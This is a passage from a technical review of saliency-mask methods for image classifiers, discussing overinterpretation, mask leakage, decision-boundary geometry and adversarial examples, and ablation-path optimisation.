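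An odd mask can reflect a pattern the network learned from its training data rather than an adversarial effect. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon by hand lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce appear to contain more spoons than jars, so the network had probably learned a real pattern in the dataset.

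Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, make the stronger claim that even scattered pixels in which people see nothing can carry real information about the class. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. A faithful mask for such a classifier should look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible-looking masks would hide the problem.

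They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they removed pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the confidence in the predicted class, and kept the last 5 per cent (about 51 of 1,024 pixels). On ImageNet this would have taken around 4 billion runs of the network per photograph, so they used the mask gradient to remove 100 pixels at a time and kept 10 per cent. They replaced the removed pixels with the average colour.

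They then measured the original network's accuracy on the remaining pixels, and trained new networks from scratch on only those pixels. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and share of pixels kept | Whole photographs | Original network, chosen pixels | Original network, random pixels | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
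|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images from only the chosen 5 per cent of pixels. They were right 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The original CIFAR-10 networks were, on average, slightly more confident when given only the chosen pixels than when given the whole images.

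Carter and colleagues rightly stress that the kept pixels are unaltered, unlike those of an adversarial example. But the classifier also receives the flat colour around them and the sharp edges where the two meet, so the original networks' results alone cannot rule out an artefact. The results fit the linear illustration, in which a chosen set of pixels has a large effect and a random set of the same size has almost none.

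The evidence for real information comes from the new networks, with random pixels as the baseline. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 64.5 per cent accuracy with random pixels and 71.4 per cent with chosen ones, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the choice. On CIFAR-10 the choice mattered much more, raising accuracy from about 50 to over 90 per cent.

The shape of the mask may be another source of that gain. If the search tends to keep pixels in one arrangement for birds and in another for ships, a new network can learn the label from the arrangement and ignore the colours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape alone can leak the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how retrained networks learn to rely on the leaked information, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature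 Attribution* (2026) includes a separate evaluation designed to reduce such leakage.

Some of Carter and colleagues' own results suggest that the selected pixels gave away the prediction of the network that chose them. ResNet20 reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on whole photographs, but 94.9 per cent when trained on the few pixels that ResNet18 had selected, which is almost exactly ResNet18's own accuracy on those pixels. ResNet18 dropped from 95.2 per cent on whole photographs to 92.5 per cent on the pixels that ResNet20 had selected. In both cases, accuracy was close to that of the network that had selected the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude instead that the pixels carry information that any architecture can use.

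Networks already trained on whole photographs did poorly on pixels selected by another network. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, reached only 25.8 per cent on them. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset contains many different patterns and each network learns its own. The same result would also occur if the pixels worked only because of flaws peculiar to the first network.

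The location of the pixels was not stable either. The pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of the rule for breaking ties. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the pixels clustered nearer the centre.

Random pixels do not have the leakage problem. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) states the condition precisely: the mutual information between class C and mask M,

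I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C),

is the amount by which knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the mask. It is zero if the mask does not depend on the class. The accuracy of about 50 per cent with random pixels therefore shows that sparse pixels on CIFAR-10 carry real information. How much the chosen pixels add to it is still unclear.

### Tests that would separate the cases

Carter and colleagues address whether the marked pattern carries information about the class, while Sagemüller and Verdier's objection concerns whether the network used that pattern to label the whole photograph. These are separate questions, so both could be right about the same mask.

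Retraining can show whether the kept pixels carry information if it includes a control for the mask's shape. One could train another set of networks on images in which every kept pixel is white and every removed pixel is black. If these networks do about as well as those that see the colours, the accuracy is no evidence that the colours matter. If they do much worse, the kept pixels carry information beyond their arrangement.

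For the question of use, the constraint that Wagner and colleagues built into their search is a promising starting point. It compares the network's inner units for the blend and for the original photograph. For the common type of unit whose output is never negative, the rule is

0 ≤ h(x_m) ≤ h(x0),

where h is the unit's activity. The blend may weaken a feature that the network detected in the photograph, but may not create or strengthen one. To enforce this, they block the parts of the gradient that would break the rule. When they repeated the search for absent classes with this constraint, it succeeded for 0.2 per cent of photographs on VGG16 and for none on the other three networks. *HyenaPixel* (2024) uses the same defence because mask optimisation can otherwise favour adversarial masks.

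Repeating a search with the constraint would show whether a preservation mask depends on activity that the photograph did not cause. It would be less useful for deletion masks, because the constraint allows any reduction in activity. A few well-placed specks that switch off the units responding to the robin would satisfy it. Wagner and colleagues measured the constraint's success only on searches that build up a class from a grey image, so its value against adversarial deletion is largely unknown.

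Fong and Vedaldi used a simpler check that applies to deletion. They smoothed their finished masks, turned them into all-or-nothing regions, and replaced those regions in 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant colour, noise or blur. The class score fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the masks did not depend on fine detail or on one particular baseline. A mask that fails this check could be adversarial, or it could mark a real pattern of scattered pixels like those Carter and colleagues describe, since smoothing would destroy both.

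## What has been measured about the shape of decision boundaries

How easily a mask search finds an adversarial mask depends on how close the decision boundary is to the image and how the boundary curves. Researchers have measured both, though mostly around unaltered photographs and on small images.

### Distance and curvature

According to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), the boundary f_i(x) = f_j(x) in networks with smooth units is a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of images. A 32×32 colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so the boundaries around it have 3,071 dimensions.

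The distance from an image x to the boundary is the length of the smallest change r that alters the label:

d(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) that the shortest change that takes an input to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle, like the shortest route to a wall.

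No one can compute this minimum exactly for a deep network, so researchers run an attack and record how far it had to move the image. The result is only an upper limit, because a better attack might find a closer boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example in which the straight line from a photograph to a known adversarial image crosses the boundary much sooner than the earlier measurement of 0.494 implied. Distances also vary widely between images in the same dataset. An attack limited to moving an image by 0.5 cannot find an adversarial version of any image farther than that from the boundary.

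To measure curvature at a point on the boundary, cut the surface with a flat plane that contains the perpendicular and one direction v along the surface. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. In symbols,

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖), with F = f_j − f_i,

where i is the image's own class, ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, both at the boundary point. If the region of "robin" were a ball of radius 10, every curvature would be 0.1. A positive value means that the boundary wraps around the image, like the inside of a bowl. A negative value means that it bends away, like a dome with its top towards the image, and zero means that it is locally flat. At a distance t along the surface, the boundary has moved about κt²/2 away from where a flat one would be.

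The first principal curvature is the greatest curvature in any direction, the second is the greatest in any direction perpendicular to that one, and so on through all 3,071. The mean curvature is their average.

Many networks use units that make the scores piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) therefore defines curvature as the angle between neighbouring pieces. Other researchers estimate curvature from gradients at nearby points, or train a network with smooth units instead.

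### Rival pictures of the boundary

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images. Paiton and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with the idea that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets. Yu and colleagues (2019) suggest that the boundary has sharp protrusions. In either case, an attack would have to move the image in one particular direction, because the boundary would be much farther away in most others.

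The opposing view is that adversarial examples fill large, continuous subspaces, so the boundary is close to the input in many perpendicular directions and also between them. Fawzi and colleagues describe a boundary that is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. This is compatible with large adversarial subspaces but hard to reconcile with spikes that are narrow on all sides, because the tip of such a spike would curve strongly in every direction.

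### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues first tested whether the images of one class form a single connected region. They took pairs of images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave the same label, and looked for a path between each pair that stayed in the class. Their algorithm starts with a straight line. If part of the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint back into the class and repeats the procedure on both halves.

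The experiment used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs in which the second image was an adversarial example made from a photograph of another class, and 1,000 in which it was an adversarial example made from a random image. The algorithm found a route between the two images every time, so these adversarial images were connected to the genuine members of the class. However, it checked only sampled points along each line, so it could have missed a very thin gap.

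The regions that a classifier assigns to each class are not convex. A straight line between two photographs with the same label stayed in the class about 80 per cent of the time, but a random blend of five or more such photographs usually fell outside it.

Fawzi and colleagues then measured curvature at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small networks, LeNet and NiN. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and more of the few large ones were negative than positive. Their printed formula subtracts the two scores in the opposite order from the one above, which would reverse the sign if taken literally. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, nevertheless interpret the result using the sign convention used here, as an indication that class regions are far from convex.

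The boundary curved strongly in partly the same directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 shared directions from only 100 training images, and the boundary near new images also curved strongly along the leading ones. Random noise has about 25 per cent of its length within those 200 directions, close to the expected √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26. The figure was 64 per cent for adversarial changes on LeNet and 60 per cent on NiN, but only about 10 per cent for the difference between two photographs.

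Curvature also helps explain universal perturbations, which are single small changes that each mislead a classifier on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that modelling the boundary as flat explains only part of this vulnerability.

Paiton and colleagues dispute the formulas behind some earlier curvature measurements. They tested two of them on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1/R, and report large errors. One formula's error is harmless because it comes from an extra value. In ten dimensions with R = 1, the formula gives nine correct curvatures of 1 and an extra 0 for the direction perpendicular to the surface, so the average error is 0.1, which is the figure they report. Fawzi and colleagues keep only the non-zero values, so this error does not affect their measurements.

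The other formula does not scale the gradient to length 1, and Paiton and colleagues report an error of about 150 for it in the same test. Fawzi and colleagues' paper also omits this step. That may be only a misprint, since they call the matrix in question a projection, and it is one only if the gradient has length 1.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the decision boundary in many directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each architecture, they compared an ordinary network with one that was also trained on adversarially altered images.

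For each image, researchers searched for the shortest change that alters the label. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. The altered images had to keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.

The table shows how many of the 100 images ResNet-50 still labelled correctly after a change of a given length. Paiton and colleagues multiply these shares by each network's overall accuracy, so their figures have been divided by that accuracy to give the counts here.

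| Length of change | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly, alters each of the 3,072 values by about one brightness level out of 255. On the ordinary network, a change of this length was enough to alter the label of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth, a result that isolated pockets would not produce.

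The boundary must also bend somewhere around these images, even if it is nearly flat in most directions at any one point. With ten classes, at most nine boundaries surround an image's own class, one for each other class. Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions for every image, but nine flat boundaries could supply at most nine, because any further direction would run parallel to all of them.

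Paiton and colleagues then searched for the boundary between the 50 directions. Within the subspace spanned by the first 2, 3 or more of them, they drew 100 random directions and measured the distance to the boundary along each one. The average distance rose smoothly as they added dimensions, but more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the increase came with the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary lay much farther away between two of the directions than along either of them.

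Curvature was measured on versions of ResNet-50 with smooth units, for 50 of the images and ten directions each. The measurements used the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to the boundary tilts as one moves along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. On average, the boundary was more curved at points the attack had found than at boundary points between two test images. Curvature was also more extreme within the subspace of attack directions than within random subspaces, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that adversarial changes favour the curved directions.

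Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images, although the abstract could be read as saying that distances shrink. It also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial points and between test images, though less so in random subspaces. Training method mattered far more than architecture. Adversarial training also tended to increase the variety of other classes near an image, for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50 and six on WideResNet.

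Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results refute both isolated pockets and sharp protrusions. Their evidence is strong for isolated pockets but weaker for protrusions, because 50 directions are under 2 per cent of the 3,072 available. The search is also greedy, meaning it fixes each direction before looking for the next, and the distances it finds are only upper limits.

The distances between the directions may be too low as well. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which could leave out up to 60 per cent of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The missing points probably tend to be more distant.

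The results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are less clear. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of the test images. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network, the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range 90 per cent of the time. When the MNIST networks were retrained from five different starting points, the distances for a given image varied less than the distances between images did.

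Separate evidence indicates that class regions are large. A random line in a room will often meet a wide sheet but will almost certainly miss another line. Similarly, the fewer dimensions a random slice of image space needs before it meets a class region, the more dimensions that region must have. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) uses this method on CIFAR-10 and finds that slices of relatively few dimensions already contain images that a network assigns to the class with at least 50 per cent confidence. The class regions therefore have nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions of image space. Regions this large can contain many images that the network confidently classifies as "bird" but that look nothing like one.

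### Random noise and chosen changes

If the boundary is so close in so many directions, one might expect random noise to cross it often. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain why it usually does not. Suppose the boundary is flat near an image with n values and lies at distance ε. If the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image, with δ at least as large as ε, its chance of crossing the boundary is at most

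½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Only the part of the noise that points directly towards the boundary helps to cross it. For an input with 3,072 values, random noise typically has about 1/√3,072 of its length, or 1.8 per cent, along any given direction. Noise five times as long as the shortest attack typically covers only 9 per cent of the distance to the boundary. The formula gives it a chance of crossing below 10⁻²⁷.

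Sutton and colleagues compared gradient attacks with random changes on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on 90 per cent of test images (the median over the class pairs). For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random changes. When the changes were up to twice the length of the attack, at least one changed the label for 0.17 per cent of the images. This rose to 2.6 per cent at up to five times the length and 41 per cent at up to ten times. On ImageNet, with changes of up to ten times the attack length, the figure was 2.5 per cent for ResNet50 and 1.4 per cent for VGG19.

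These results confirm that random noise is inefficient, but it worked much more often than it would if the boundary were flat. Under the formula, noise ten times the attack length has at most a one in ten million chance of success per try on a CIFAR-10 image. Even 2,000 tries should therefore almost never produce a success, but at least one try succeeded for 41 per cent of the images.

The attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance was half the measured one, the formula would give about one success in a hundred tries, which is more than enough to explain the result. For the affected ImageNet images, the true distance would have to be about a tenth of the measured one. It seems more likely that the boundary bends around some of those images, so that noise can cross it in many directions.

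Random tests do not reveal a classifier's vulnerability when a small but definite gap separates images from the boundary, though an attack that follows the gradient can still cross that gap. In a model that Sutton and colleagues construct, the typical distance to the boundary instead shrinks towards zero as images gain more pixels, and random noise causes errors at a steady rate. The 100 random directions that Paiton and colleagues drew in each subspace show where the boundary usually lies, but for the same reason they could easily miss a narrow spike.

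### Just across the boundary

Bell and colleagues used random noise to study the regions around adversarial images. They define an image's persistence as the largest noise level up to which at least 70 per cent of noisy copies keep the image's label. For goldfinch photographs from ImageNet, the average persistence on VGG16 was 0.0146, compared with 0.0011 for adversarial images made from them. On AlexNet the figures were 0.0155 and 0.0049.

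The difference in persistence between natural and adversarial images depends on the network. In the simplest MNIST networks, adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones (1.68 against 0.93 in one case). Attacks on these networks had to change images so much that the altered images lay deep inside another class's region.

On the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial image, persistence dropped abruptly at the boundary. Bell and colleagues infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class, which fits the negative mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues found near images in ordinary networks. Little curvature is needed. Suppose the mean curvature at a CIFAR-10 boundary point is −0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. Each of the 3,071 directions along the surface shifts the boundary by −0.01 × 0.05²/2 on average.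 Together they shift it by about −0.038, or about three-quarters of the noise's standard deviation. About 78 per cent of the noisy copies then land on the original side, compared with 50 per cent for a flat boundary.

Bell and colleagues also measured the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. At each crossing, they sampled 5,000 nearby boundary points and computed the direction in which these points varied least, which approximates the perpendicular to the boundary. Lines between two test images crossed at a slant. Lines to adversarial images crossed at closer to a right angle but usually did not reach it.

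Some of that difference follows from geometry, since the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it. The shallow angle at which lines between ordinary images meet the boundary is more informative. If a line meets a flat boundary at 10 degrees, the boundary is nearly six times as far away along the line as along the shortest route. Two photographs can therefore seem well separated while the boundary lies close to both. Bell and colleagues suggest that these shallow angles may contribute to adversarial vulnerability, alongside the number of dimensions.

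### Larger images

Most of these measurements come from very small images, and image size appears to matter. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked classifiers at each size. The smallest distortion that achieved a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Forcing one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and this difference also fell as resolution rose.

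There is a well-known mathematical argument for such an effect. Shafahi and colleagues proved that an image from a given class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The proof assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to that class. U is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, U is 1, and the formula guarantees an adversarial example within distance 1 for more than 99 per cent of images. But if the class fills only a millionth of the space, U is at least a million, and the formula no longer guarantees an adversarial example within that distance.

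Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that real image classes are concentrated in this way, and more so at higher resolution. The theorem therefore does not explain their results, and they leave open whether the geometry, the images or the networks are the cause. Whatever the cause, distances measured on 32-pixel images probably do not apply to the larger photographs that mask methods usually explain.

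### Retrained networks

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, asked how much of the decision boundary stays the same when a network is retrained from new random weights. They took the plane through three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the label a network gave to each of 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks label the same, averaged over 500 such planes.

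The table gives the score in per cent for retrained networks of the same architecture. Adam and SGD are two common training algorithms. Sharpness-aware training favours weights that can change slightly without making the network much worse.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| VGG | 81.2 | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| ViT | 69.6 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
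| MLP-Mixer | 67.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 |

Convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG, which scan an image with small filters, had similar decision regions. The regions of ViT and MLP-Mixer differed from these and from each other. Wider convolutional networks had more reproducible decision regions.

Decision boundaries were no longer reproducible in networks just large enough to fit their training data. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on data in which 20 per cent of the images had wrong labels. At about a sixth of the standard width, the network could fit most of these labels, and the decision regions on planes through input space broke into many small fragments that changed with each training run. At twice that width, there were far fewer fragments. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) counts such regions on planes through three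 images of the same class, in input space and in a network's inner layers.

All these planes pass through real photographs. When Somepalli and colleagues instead used three images with shuffled pixels, the regions were large and smooth. A masked photograph is neither a real photograph nor a shuffled image, and the predictions of retrained networks can differ much more on it, as those of Carter and colleagues' two ResNet18s did on the pixels chosen for the first network.

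## How irregular boundaries change the optimal mask

A search for the smallest sufficient region moves the image towards the decision boundary and stops there, so a small irregularity in the boundary can determine which mask is optimal. Ablation paths make this effect easier to analyse because their score measures how far along a sequence of masks one can go before the classifier changes its label.

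### From one mask to a path

An ablation path assigns a mask φ(t) to every time t from 0 to 1. Its values are removed shares, so φ = 1 − m. Sagemüller and Verdier impose three conditions:

- φ(0) is 0 everywhere and φ(1) is 1 everywhere, so the path leads from the photograph to the baseline.
- If t₁ ≤ t₂, then φ(t₁) ≤ φ(t₂) at every pixel, so the path never restores what it has removed.
- The average of φ(t) over the picture equals t, so the path removes area at a constant rate.

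On a grid of 784 cells, a path has removed the equivalent of 196 cells at t = 0.25. The constant rate is only a convention, since one can re-time any sequence that meets the other two conditions. It makes t equal to the fraction of the area removed.

The simplest path sets φ(t) = t everywhere and fades the whole photograph evenly into the baseline, along the same straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. Sagemüller and Verdier start their search from this path and improve it in about 50 steps, each of which runs the classifier about 20 times. A step can break the rule against restoring pixels, so they then hold each pixel's removed share constant wherever it would have fallen.

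The retaining score is the average class score along the path:

P(φ) = ∫₀¹ f_c(x_φ(t)) dt, with x_φ(t) = (1 − φ(t))·x0 + φ(t)·x1.

Suppose the robin's score stays at 0.9 until the path has removed 60 per cent of the picture, falls steadily to 0 at 80 per cent, and stays there. The retaining score is the average over the path, 0.9 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.63. It has no area penalty λ because the path covers every removed area from 0 to 1. The dissipating score is 1 minus this average, so it is higher for paths that destroy the class early.

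### A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1

Sagemüller and Verdier connect paths to single masks through a simplified classifier, whose score is 1 inside the class region and 0 outside it. Suppose a path crosses the boundary once, at time t*. The score is 1 before t* and 0 afterwards, so

P(φ) = ∫₀^t* 1 dt + ∫_t*^1 0 dt = t*.

By the constant-rate condition, t* is also the area the path has removed when it crosses the boundary. Maximising the retaining score therefore means finding the mask on the boundary that removes the most area. For this classifier, the preservation objective has the same solution if λ is small enough, since removing the most area means keeping the least.

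The argument holds only if a path can reach the best mask without leaving the class on the way. A single-mask search doesn't have this requirement because it evaluates only the final blend. The argument also holds only if the path crosses the class boundary once. A path that stays in the class until 0.30, leaves it, and returns from 0.50 to 0.90 scores 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, the same as a path that crosses once at 0.70.

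Sagemüller and Verdier acknowledge that real paths may cross several times or change gradually. When they need one mask from a path, they take the last one for which the target class still ranks first. In the example with a return, that is the mask at 0.90, even though the label had already changed at 0.30.

### A jump between two routes

Suppose two routes lead from the robin photograph towards the baseline (the numbers here are invented). A regular route removes the fence and sky first and crosses the boundary at 0.70. The other follows a boundary outlier, a narrow part of the "robin" region that reaches unusually far, and crosses at 0.72. A perfect search picks the second route, and its mask at the crossing keeps a few marks in the sky.

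If a slight change to the classifier shortens the outlier so that this route crosses at 0.69, the best score falls only from 0.72 to 0.70, but the mask moves from the sky to the bird. The best score can never change by more than the largest change in any route's score. There is no such limit on how far the winning route can move, so a stable score is no evidence of a stable mask.

Many outliers make this worse. Suppose 100 outliers cross at times scattered independently around 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical outlier is clearly worse than the regular route, which crosses at 0.70. But the best of the 100 crosses at about 0.73 on average, and the regular route is best only about one time in ten. If retraining replaced these outliers with 100 new ones, the best score would usually change by a few hundredths, but a different route would almost always be best.

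### A flat optimum

A mask can also move a long way without any jump, if the objective hardly changes around its optimum. Let J be a loss with its minimum at the mask m*, where its gradient is zero. A small disturbance, such as noise in the photograph, adds g to the gradient. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero, so

H·Δm + g ≈ 0, and therefore Δm ≈ −H⁻¹·g.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the mask values. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) derives the general rule the same way, by differentiating the condition that the gradient is zero, and extends it to maxima.

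How far the optimal mask moves depends on the curvature of the objective, which is different from the curvature of the decision boundary. For example, suppose the objective's curvature along some direction is 0.01. A gradient change of 0.001 then moves the optimum by 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, a tenth of the range of a mask value. Keeping the old mask would have made the objective worse by only ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, and few searches are precise enough to detect that difference.

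The formula holds only for small disturbances and for mask values strictly between 0 and 1. A small disturbance does not change a value that the search has pushed firmly against either limit.

Ablation paths have an extreme form of this flatness. With the 0-or-1 classifier, the order in which a path removes objects before t* has no effect on the score as long as the image stays in the class, so the sky can go before or after the fence. Sagemüller and Verdier saw something similar with real classifiers. When they averaged all the masks on a path into one heatmap, masks far from the boundary contributed contrasts that were unstable in much the same way as plain gradient maps. The mask at the boundary crossing usually gave better results.

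The average of two ablation paths is also an ablation path, so scoring it tests which kind of instability separates them. If the average scores as well as the originals, the two paths lie on the same flat stretch. If it scores much lower, they probably belong to separate routes. A low score is weaker evidence because averaging also creates half-removed regions, and the classifier may respond to those in odd ways.

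### The picture of a folded boundary

To explain adversarial masks, Sagemüller and Verdier propose that the decision boundary is crinkled, almost like a fractal, and that small parts of a class region reach much further than most of it. They think these parts are "thin outreaching folds rather than standalone islands", meaning each is still attached to the region.

The rule against restoring pixels might seem to keep a path out of such folds, but it is weaker than it looks. Take any mask φ* that removes an area a, and scale it up from nothing:

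φ(t) = (t/a)·φ* for t up to a.

Each pixel's removed share rises steadily and the removed area is exactly t, so this is a valid first part of an ablation path. It moves the image in a straight line from the photograph to the chosen blend. A path can therefore follow any fold that runs straight from the photograph to a point that some mask can produce. It can also follow a bent fold if every pixel keeps moving towards the baseline. The only folds it cannot follow are those that require a pixel to turn back, as when a patch of sky must first darken and later brighten.

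A path can also reach an island by leaving the class and crossing a gap. A gap of 0.05 lowers the retaining score of the 0-or-1 classifier by only 0.05, so a high score alone is not enough to tell whether the path followed a fold or crossed to an island.

Sagemüller and Verdier illustrate the idea with a two-dimensional sketch, in which the best retaining path detours along an outlier and approaches the baseline from a different side. They warn that the sketch is crude and omits the rule against restoring pixels. The rest of their case comes from how their searches behaved.

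Without regularisation, some searches reached nearly perfect scores, meaning the classifier kept its label until almost nothing of the photograph was left. With weak smoothing, the scores for 100 COCO photographs also included a separate group of very high values, which disappeared when the researchers smoothed the masks more. Such a group would be expected if some searches find an outlier and others do not, although these scores were for pairs of paths, which may not behave like single paths.

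Single retaining paths also did badly in the pointing game. On 100 photographs from VOC, they pointed at the labelled object 44.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always pointing at the centre. On COCO they did slightly better than the centre, with 30.2 per cent against 26.5. Flat optima or a classifier that uses the background could also produce such results. None of these observations measures the boundary, so the folds remain a hypothesis.

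### Near the photograph

The hypothesis covers two cases that require different evidence. For a deletion mask, the outlier belongs to another class and extends towards the photograph. For a preservation mask, it belongs to "robin" and extends towards the baseline.

Paiton and colleagues found a close boundary in 50 perpendicular directions around the photograph, which is evidence that the nearby regions of another class are not just a few rare spikes. Folds fit the evidence better, because the boundary that Fawzi and colleagues measured resembles a fold in a tablecloth, which curves sharply across its crest and hardly at all along it.

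Fawzi and colleagues found that the average curvature changes sign when one starts from an adversarial image just across the boundary instead of from the original image. The boundary then wraps around the adversarial image, as if the image sat inside a bulge of the other class. These bulges seem to be broad and common, so the term "outlier" doesn't describe them well.

Neither study shows how far a class region extends towards a baseline, because masking moves an image much further than the distances they measured. If a CIFAR-10 image and its baseline differ by about 0.25 in each of the 3,072 values, removing 70 per cent of the image moves it by 0.25 × √(0.7 × 3,072), or about 11.6. Paiton and colleagues found the ordinary ResNet-50's boundary within 0.5 of each image in the first ten directions around it. A class region could have a smooth edge on that scale and still have long, thin folds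 elsewhere.

### Long moves

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on long moves. The method moves a photograph of one class, such as a goose, towards a photograph of another, such as a Scottish terrier. Each step follows the direction to the terrier, minus the part that lies along the gradient of the goose loss, so it hardly affects the goose score. A tiny correction then raises the score again.

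They did this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square distance of 0.008, or about two brightness levels out of 255, but the network still gave them the label of the starting photograph. Images along the straight line from the starting photograph to the final image also stayed in that class, with an average confidence of 0.96.

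If the network labels the unaltered terrier correctly, the line from the same goose to that terrier must leave the "goose" region before it ends. The two lines start at the same point and end about two brightness levels apart, so the "goose" region must be thin in at least one direction near the far end of the lines, as the fold hypothesis requires.

Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled 66 points in the triangle formed by a photograph and two of its final images to see what lies between two such lines. Confidence averaged 0.56 overall and 0.96 at the 21 points on the two lines, so it must average only about 0.37 at the other 45. The class region therefore resembles a star with separate limbs. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same calculation gives about 0.78 for the points off the lines, so the limbs of its class region largely merge.

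Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that there may be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes. If so, long folds are common, and a mask search has a great many of them to select from. This situation is closer to the illustration with 100 outliers than to the one with a single outlier.

These paths, however, lead to other photographs, not to a baseline. Their corrections can also push any pixel up or down, while a mask can only place a pixel between the photograph and the baseline. A rough calculation suggests that masks may still be able to change the image enough. If the photograph and baseline differ by 0.25 in a typical pixel, a mask that keeps a 5 per cent trace of the photograph in half the pixels moves those pixels by 0.0125 from the baseline. The root-mean-square change is about 0.009, close to the 0.008 that sufficed for the terriers, and the mask has removed 97.5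 per cent of the area. This could explain the nearly perfect scores of unregularised paths, but it is unknown whether such a restricted change usually suffices.

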